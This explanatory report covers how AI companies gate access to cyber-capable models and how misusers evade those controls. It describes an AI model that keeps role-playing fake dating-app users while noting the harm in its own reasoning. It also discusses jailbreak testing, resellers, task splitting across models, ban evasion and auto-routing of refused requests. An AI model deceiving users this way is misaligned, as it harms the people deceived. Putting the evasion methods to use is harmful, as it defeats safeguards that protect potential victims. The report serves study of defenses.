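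Anthropic kept the list short because the same model could help attackers. A small group could start repairs early, and Anthropic could check each member's security. This reasoning is most persuasive for widely used software that a few organizations maintain. It is less persuasive for a hospital's badly configured network, because Microsoft can't repair that from outside.

The numbers in this dispute are hard to compare. Most of the thousands of users OpenAI cited were going to get existing models with fewer interruptions. OpenAI at first gave GPT‑5.4‑Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Anthropic was counting organizations. If each of 50 partners had let 100 engineers use Mythos Preview, 5,000 people would have had access. More people may have used Anthropic's most permissive model than OpenAI's, but neither company's announcement gives the figures needed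 to tell.

Since then each company has moved toward the other's position. Anthropic accepts individual security researchers on ordinary paid plans, aims to answer them within two days, and gives them access to Mythos. OpenAI has closed applications for Red to individuals and added another approval step for GPT‑6 Cyber. Independent researchers may now get more access from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Both companies seem to have concluded that they can offer defensive help widely but should give help with attacks only to organizations they have vetted closely.

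### Who decides who gets protection?

Critics object that private companies now decide which banks, hospitals and governments get the best defensive tools first. Glasswing is a prominent example. Anthropic had not published a full list of its Glasswing partners when Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* appeared in April, so outsiders could not check whether the choices were fair.

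Published criteria partly address this problem, because a firm can now read what Red Team Access requires and prepare the evidence. But the companies keep a lot of discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. Very few companies supply models this capable, so someone who is turned down has fewer alternatives than a customer rejected by a bank, who could seek much the same account from a competitor.

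Shevlane responded to the worry about centralized power, described earlier, by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He added that publishing a model gives nobody a say in how other people use it. Events in 2026 partly support his first point, since the US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access and helped develop the life sciences program. But it is one government, and organizations abroad, such as a hospital in Denmark, have no vote over it or Anthropic. The government's involvement has also favored its own country. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations while it worked with officials on extending access to other organizations in the US and abroad.

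The second part of Shevlane's answer is stronger. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, the Danish hospital could have used them, but so could anyone planning to attack it, and the hospital would have had no influence over how they did so. That is a good argument against publishing the weights, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should be the one to choose who gets access.

Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the proposal mentioned earlier, regulators would make that choice. It sorts AI systems into three tiers by capability and purpose:

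- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited systems for students and the public, with weights that anyone may download.
- AI for Exploration covers stronger systems for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organizations could use, for approved purposes and with a record of each use.

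A regulator would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the seriousness of its field of use, and a combination of intended purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings would decide the system's tier, so a very capable model sold as a school tutor would count as frontier AI.

This simple rule fits Fable and Mythos badly because they are the same model. A regulator that rated the underlying capability would put both in the top tier, and the public would lose Fable even for work unrelated to hacking or biology. A regulator could instead rate Fable with its safeguards on, but it would then have to judge how well they work. *MAIAM* considers safety when setting the conditions within a tier, but does not let a harmless purpose lower the tier set by a system's capability.

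The proposal also acknowledges that restricting frontier systems "concentrates capability in fewer hands". Its broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers would reduce that concentration but not eliminate it. If a public body chose who gets access, its choices would be easier to challenge, but someone would still have to decide whether a water company should have priority over a university.

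### Small defenders and public agencies

Organizations that already have good security tend to have the strongest applications. A large bank has certified testers, managed devices and an annual report with a section on cybersecurity, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have none of these. Individuals can join Anthropic's lowest tier, but they can't get help with writing attack code, which some research on security flaws requires. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. These models also need a lot of computing power, and Axios noted that not everyone will be willing to pay for it.

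Some public agencies were also left out at first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's essential systems, was not part of Glasswing in April, according to an Axios report cited by Tech Brew. The National Security Agency, however, was already using Mythos. OpenAI was not yet offering GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to US agencies, though it was in talks with them. By December, government teams could apply to both companies for access.

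Anthropic's main reply is that small defenders need the model's results more than access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model toward an attack, and that a product that returns only a suggested repair or a security alert is much safer to distribute. In August the company let enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through such a product, Claude Security, and began working with security firms to build Mythos into the firms' tools. It also set aside $35 million in usage credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

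In October, Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans for open-source projects. It also began sending engineers, along with its models, to help defend the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport. OpenAI also has a program that offers free scanning, which had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

This is a good reply for people who maintain code, but a weaker one for people who only run it. A small water utility can't repair its supplier's software, and it may have nobody to install a fix when the supplier releases one. Scans can also add work. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A volunteer who receives 50 reports of possible flaws needs time or paid help, which the scan doesn't provide. Sending engineers addresses this more directly but, unlike scanning, can't be automated.

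A scanner also can't replace a penetration test. It examines code for flaws, while a tester may try stolen passwords, exploit badly configured servers or use any other method a real intruder would. Small organizations usually hire outside firms for these tests, and those firms can apply for Red Team Access and for permission to serve clients. The small organization then benefits without being vetted itself, if it can afford the firm.

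### Identity and intent

Checking a passport confirms who someone is but reveals little about what they plan to do. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in May, writing that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized. Vetting is best at establishing who the user is. To assess targets and authorization, the companies rely heavily on what applicants declare and on monitoring after admission.

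In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programs to banks' "know your customer" checks. A bank verifies a customer, learns the customer's normal activity, and examines unusual transactions, with closer scrutiny of customers in risky lines of work. Helton, a critic of these restrictions, found it unclear whether the purpose was safety or legal protection for Anthropic if someone used its model in a break-in.

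Monitoring for unusual activity works less well for penetration testers than for bank customers. A bank can spot a shopkeeper who suddenly sends large sums abroad because other shopkeepers rarely do. But penetration testers attack computers as part of their ordinary work, so a dishonest one may look much like an honest one. Unusual activity is therefore least informative in the tiers with the fewest restrictions on the model. To distinguish honest testers from dishonest ones, the provider would need to know who owns each target and whether the owner agreed to the test. Anthropic requires a company's own testing team to confirm that it gets such permission, but the team confirms this only once, when it applies, which doesn't show that the owner agreed to any particular test.

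Programs also vet some users only through their employer. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, and on larger plans an administrator can add people without a new application. Anthropic then trusts the employer to have hired honest people. Red Team Access is stricter, since only members of the team named in the application can join and the organization must attest to background checks.

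The companies reply that identity still matters, even if it doesn't reveal intent. Someone who has supplied a passport and an employer's registration number has more to lose than someone with an anonymous account, and will find it harder to return after a ban. Evidence of past work also helps, because a criminal can invent a job description in minutes but would need time and money to acquire two certified testers and a year-old business. These measures should deter opportunists and people who need to stay anonymous. They do much less against a real security professional who decides to misuse the access, or a government that can set up a genuine company and wait a year.

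## What do rate limits and account checks stop?

Rate limits and account checks stop people who give up after a ban or two, and they make large-scale misuse slower and more expensive. They do much less to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer and can keep opening accounts. Someone rejected by a vetted program can still sign up for an ordinary account, where preventing misuse depends on these controls and the public model's refusals instead of vetting.

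### Controls on an ordinary account

Providers refuse service in some countries. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and Anthropic doesn't support China, Russia or Iran. A VPN, which sends a connection through a computer in another country, can hide where a user is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that Russian users ran an influence campaign using VPNs to hide their location. Another Russian group did the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

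Even when users can get around a regional block, it lets a provider ban their accounts without proving that their work is harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. The biology classifier let most of this work through because the same research can lead to painkillers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May for evading its regional rules.

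Request quotas cap how much an account can ask for per minute or per day. Providers often tie them to spending tiers, so a new customer starts with a low cap and gets a higher one after paying for a while. This puts someone whose accounts keep getting banned at a disadvantage, because each new account starts over at the low cap.

Most ordinary users never show a passport. Anthropic can require one when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

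Providers also monitor activity across requests to find patterns that no single request reveals. For example, it is routine to ask whether one mail server is out of date, but unusual to ask this about the mail servers of 30 government ministries. If the pattern looks suspicious enough, the provider bans the account.

OpenAI has added a way to give flagged users less help with dual-use work without banning them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for accounts the company considers higher risk, GPT‑6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring systems take in more context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model itself.

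### An invented example: 20 accounts

Suppose someone misusing a model needs one harmful answer. In this invented example, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d = 0.02.

An attempt can end in success (probability p), in a ban (probability (1 − p)d), or in neither, in which case the misuser tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the account's story, so the chance that it ends in success is

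p / (p + (1 − p)d) = p / (p + d − pd) = 0.001 / 0.02098 ≈ 4.8%.

A single account has only a 4.8% chance of succeeding, but with 20 new accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^20, or about 63%.

The formula doesn't include the quota, so a lower quota makes the effort take longer but still gives the misuser an average of 48 attempts per account. A lower quota changes the odds only if the provider uses the extra time for further checks. Suppose that, in addition to the checks on each attempt, a review at the end of each day has a 5% chance of banning each account that is still active.

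| Quota | Average life of an account without daily review | Chance of success with 20 accounts, no daily review | The same with daily review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts a day | About 1 day | 62% | 61% |
| 5 attempts a day | About 10 days | 62% | 49% |
| 1 attempt a day | About 7 weeks | 62% | 25% |

A quota and a slow, careful review are more effective together than either is alone, because the quota allows more time for the review. At 50 attempts a day, most accounts finish before the review has much chance to catch them, while at one a day, the review catches most of them first.

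Better safeguards can also reduce the 62% to 39%, either by doubling the chance of a ban or by halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. Stricter refusals for flagged users make attempts less likely to succeed. If each failed attempt that doesn't lead to a ban has a 10% chance of getting the account flagged, and flagging cuts later success rates to a tenth, the chance with 20 accounts falls to about 22% (without daily review). Flagging also has an advantage over a ban, because a banned misuser knows at once to open another account.

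The cost of a new account matters as much as the quota. The misuser needs about 21 accounts on average to succeed. If each costs $5 in money and trouble, the total is about $105. If each costs $500, the total is about $10,500, which would put off many fraudsters, though probably not an intelligence service.

The example assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. Someone misusing a model learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to work. But a provider that recognizes accounts as belonging to the same person can ban them all at once, which brings the 20 chances closer to one. Anthropic tries to do this with networks of proxy accounts by working out which organization is behind them before it acts.

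### The price of another account

The clearest evidence on re-registration comes from a platform that served dozens of life-sciences researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer service. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

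The operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through other companies that stored no data. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, but a determined group with technical staff quickly got past one of the more thorough bans on record.

Automation keeps down the cost of getting around these controls. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes groups linked to China that used or tried to use software to register premium accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several AI companies. Such users can also abuse free trials so that the provider pays for part of the operation. Identity checks would raise the cost, but some criminals have automated ways to get past those too. A Russian-speaking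 group in Anthropic's report got past them on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later.

Average underground prices for AI account credentials more than doubled during 2026, according to a September report by Google that SecurityBrief US summarized. That should deter some buyers. But Google also describes a sharp rise in demand, so the higher prices don't show that providers have become better at stopping fraudulent accounts. They also give thieves more reason to steal real accounts.

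### Misuse that needs volume

Quotas are more useful against misuse that depends on thousands of answers. In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with fake users whose messages were written by Claude. The apps told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these fake users exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

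That is roughly 169,000 messages a day. If each account could send 1,000 a day (another invented figure), the studio would need about 170 accounts at once and would have to replace every one that Anthropic banned. The studio did use many throwaway organizations, and it bought access through resellers. A quota forces a large operation to spread out like this, which costs money and leaves more traces. Companies that collect a model's answers in bulk for distillation have the same problem.

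Monitoring the content of messages worked badly here. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed how the apps made money. In a few sampled cases, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts from such proxy networks through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on understanding the fraud.

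Hacking can also require many prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test attack code. A tight quota on each account would slow this work, but it would also slow a security company doing the same work for its customers.

### Campaigns through ordinary accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did most of the hands-on work, and people intervened at a few decision points. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

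By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. One group, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. Its agents kept looking for software flaws while the operators were away, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it when it was detected. Other attackers Anthropic investigated worked for weeks using stolen corporate keys.

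OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from the company's models. Most of the methods in Anthropic's 2026 cases are still familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software flaws, but one person can now do work that used to take a team. An account that stays unbanned for a month is therefore much more useful to an attacker than it was in 2025.

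None of Anthropic's cases of direct misuse involved Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging and fits the company's view that strong safeguards push misusers toward weaker models. One researcher working on a dangerous bird flu virus exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says gave mostly clerical help. But the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable only from June, with an interruption, so Anthropic had much less time to catch people misusing it.

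Influence campaigns run through ordinary accounts vary greatly in reach. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real readers responded. OpenAI gave a much higher impact rating, Category 5, to a Russian operation in Latin America, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet Bot Mutiny reported that in most cases OpenAI didn't see the group using its models to create campaign material. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. A ban would have taken away a convenient writing tool without necessarily stopping the campaign.

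### How providers find them

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The published cases suggest that outside sources are important. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group running romance and investment scams, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts.

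Scams and propaganda have to reach the public, so people outside the AI company have a chance to notice them. The company has to catch private misuse on its own, because outsiders don't see it.

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Of these, 67.3% (about 560) had used Claude for offensive tools such as malware.

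All of these cases were detected, and Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones to describe in detail. A company that catches nine in ten misusers could publish a very similar report to one that catches one in ten. More bans in a given year could mean more misuse or better detection.

A lot can happen without making the news. When Anthropic deliberately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

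### Resellers

A reseller opens or buys many accounts and sells access to people who can't get their own, often because they live in a blocked region. Many customers presumably just want a good model for ordinary work. But the provider loses most of the information that account checks depend on. It can't tell who is asking or where they are, and several people's requests are mixed together under one account.

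Anthropic found one account, created from a random email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to write a grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application proposed deleting a gene to weaken a virus, and the classifiers didn't block it. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies also used by a banned account farm.

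Request volume and shared equipment can reveal a reseller even when the content of its customers' requests doesn't. Finding the one dangerous customer is harder, and after a ban all the customers can move to another reseller. The reseller also spreads the cost of bans across its customers. If a dozen of them share a $60 account, replacing it costs each of them $5.

Some resellers go further and build evasion into their products. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform behind the chikungunya application automatically sent it to a more permissive competing model. The platform's developer treated the safety classifiers as a customer service problem, and that one programmer's work helped dozens of researchers who might never have tried to get around the classifiers themselves.

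Buying from a reseller is also risky, which should deter a few people. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials.

### Splitting a task

Someone misusing a model can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. The attackers in the November 2025 campaign did this, and told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. A safeguard that checks each request separately may not flag any of them.

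An attacker can also send different parts of a task to different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong model with good safeguards, and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weak model that would comply. Together the two models completed tasks that neither managed well alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that real attackers also sometimes use different models at different stages. When those models belong to different companies, each company sees only its own part of the project, and a ban by one may not end it.

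Splitting up a task used to require someone who understood the whole well enough to divide it and put the results back together, which gave some protection against beginners. AI agents weaken that protection because they routinely divide work. In the Changsha group's operation, a lead agent broke up the job and handed the pieces to many other agents. Honest programmers work this way too, so splitting a task isn't suspicious in itself.

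The natural defense is to judge a whole series of requests together. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, and it widens the monitoring further for high-risk users. That should help against someone who works from one account. But a careful misuser tries not to look high-risk and can spread the requests over several accounts or companies. A provider also can't review a series of requests it hasn't stored. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share leads with other companies, which helps detect some of the misuse that a single provider would miss, though usually only after one company has noticed something.

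### What the companies promise

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI could keep that promise with strict identity checks, tight quotas, or neither if it thought its classifiers were good enough. The wording commits OpenAI to a result but lets the company judge whether it has achieved that result.

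*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so more specific promises are possible.

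The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may check its customers more carefully than its framework requires. But outsiders have little other evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives refusal rates for cyber jailbreak tests but doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI treats as high-risk, how many of those belong to actual misusers, or how often banned users return. Anthropic's report on the biology platform is unusual because it discloses how quickly a ban failed, but it covers only one operator.

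The law could eventually give these promises more force. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company could dispute an alleged violation much more easily if it had promised only appropriate safeguards than if it had promised to check every customer's identity.

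## Can a jailbreak give ordinary users the restricted capabilities?

A jailbreak could in principle give ordinary users the restricted capabilities, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. Someone who got past Fable's safeguards could use the hacking skills that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. In the tests published so far, experts have got single answers and parts of longer attacks out of Fable 5, but they have not found a jailbreak that makes it carry out whole attacks reliably.

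A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 indicates how much capability such a jailbreak would give users. Models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, succeeded in 8.8%. Three months later, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version. Fable 5.1 still passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so its safeguards withhold more capability than Fable 5's did.

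Jailbreaking OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol doesn't give a user access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which is a separately trained model. But Sol has much of the same cyber skill, so the difference may not matter much to an attacker.

### How Fable 5's classifiers work

In early July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories into which Fable 5's classifiers sort cyber requests.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
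|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit this help to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
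| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, studying malware | Allow |

Prohibited actions help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk actions are routine work for professional testers, but a classifier can't check who is asking or whether they have permission, so Fable 5 blocks them for everyone.

One boundary in this scheme depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that many public models can also find, so that someone fixes them, but it wants the request blocked if only Fable can find the flaw. The policy makes sense, but it must be hard to apply, since a request to check code for flaws reads the same whether the code contains an easy flaw or a very obscure one.

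The blocking system screens conversations in two stages. A small detector called a probe checks all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which Anthropic has trained to recognize harmful cyber work. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the system on examples of harmful exchanges, disguised in the ways it worried about most, and then on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

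The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic thinks are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and openly harmful requests score above 70. If the cutoff is 70, a harmful request disguised well enough to score 60 gets through. A cutoff of 40 blocks it, but also blocks a lot of legitimate debugging that scores 50. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would annoy people.

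At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who use Fable to write letters, so the rate for security engineers was presumably much higher. On a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on the Chrome browser's engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A model can therefore work for a few dozen steps before it is blocked, even when the user isn't trying to hide anything.

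A jailbreak that fools the classifiers may still fail against Fable 5's trained refusals or Anthropic's later review of stored traffic.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

What a user gains from a jailbreak depends on how much of the classifiers' blocking it bypasses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin, where the blocked content is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

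The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because breaking into an organization takes many steps. The attacker has to find a way in, write code to exploit it, move from one computer to the next and avoid detection. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one at each step, and every failed attempt gives the provider another chance to ban the account. A universal jailbreak works at every step. It is also easy to share, so one expert could give it to thousands of people who could never have found it themselves. The public would then in effect have access to Mythos until Anthropic blocked the jailbreak.

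Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. It expects many minor jailbreaks, some narrow harmful ones and, eventually, universal ones. It aims to make the serious ones so slow and expensive to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Tests before launch

Anthropic tested the safeguards mainly by paying people to break them. It ran a bug bounty with the security company Gray Swan, offering rewards for successful attacks, and hired several other firms. It also gave the final launch version to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which could test it however it liked.

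| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | An attack on a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, nothing universal |
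| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, some multi-step work |

The 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are less reassuring than they sound. About 98% of the bounty attempts were against Opus 4.8, behind safeguards that were similar to Fable's but, as Anthropic acknowledges, not identical. Participants also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks much, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker might be able to do both.

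Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back and try again, which makes it a harder test in that respect. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, though, and an automated attacker isn't necessarily as inventive as a person.

AISI made the most progress. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task in a row, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The team was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

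Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They roughly did so for long tasks, where AISI had only partial success after two days, but they lasted only hours for single questions. When Anthropic said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, it meant for long tasks. AISI's jailbreak might have qualified under a definition that counted answers to questions. An attacker who already knows how to hack could make good use of answers alone, but a beginner would need the model to do the work.

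### How long do safeguards hold?

Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time experts needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although they still broke every system tested. Computer Weekly described a similar rise, from minutes to several hours, in an AISI report covering several generations of models. Davies attributes the increase to engineering work on safeguards. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance, so more capable models were not much harder to break.

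In 2026 both jailbreak defenses and attacks improved. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that in January Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of attacks on its defenses had produced no universal jailbreak. In February AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By April AISI had found one for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 in six hours, and its results on GPT‑5.6 Sol, described earlier, were similar.

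AISI's specialists still seem to need hours to get a first serious result, about as long as they did at the end of that earlier rise. AISI warns against comparing its times across models, because the Fable 5 test was short and required new methods for long tasks. As of November 23, AISI's list of research posts included no follow-up on Fable 5's safeguards.

Jailbreaking is much harder for people with less skill, at least with the best-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber or biology.

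| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyber alone |

Sol did well in FAR.AI's test even though AISI had broken it repeatedly. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and held some attacks back, while AISI's testers are specialists who saw more of Sol's safeguards than an outsider would. FAR.AI also found that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A price of $14,000 would deter a casual user but not a ransomware gang that expects to collect millions.

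An attacker whom Fable refuses will try Grok 4.5 instead, for $24, if it is good enough for the job. Fable's safeguards therefore reduce risk only to the extent that Fable can do things that models easier to jailbreak can't.

Results for newer models are mostly encouraging. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, sent it more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one with help from a second, weaker model, which supplied the decisive part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own, but it reports no test of this. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

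OpenAI also reports that GPT‑6 Astra refuses far more of the company's cyber jailbreak tests than Sol did, and that the improvement holds over longer series of actions. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt involving chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT‑6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chance against Gemini 4 Neon is 6.2%. These rates are low, but an attacker can make many attempts.

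### The suspension of June 2026

The first big test of what a jailbreak means for access came three days after Fable 5 went public. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS also mentions reports from several other companies.

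Anthropic received an export control directive on June 12. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, and CNAS says this was the first time the US had used them to restrict an AI model. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

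Mythos 5 also became unavailable, although its users did not need a jailbreak. Vetted defenders lost access for two weeks because of a weakness in the public tier.

Little of the government's reasoning is public. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The published accounts don't show how much Anthropic knew before the directive arrived or how long it had to respond.

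Anthropic complied but objected. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, but said the government had not followed such a process here. It also argued that routinely recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That seems right, since AISI regularly finds jailbreaks in the models it tests.

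On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. The less restricted version therefore returned first, to a small group whose members Anthropic could identify. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, suggests that companies consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off users the order didn't cover.

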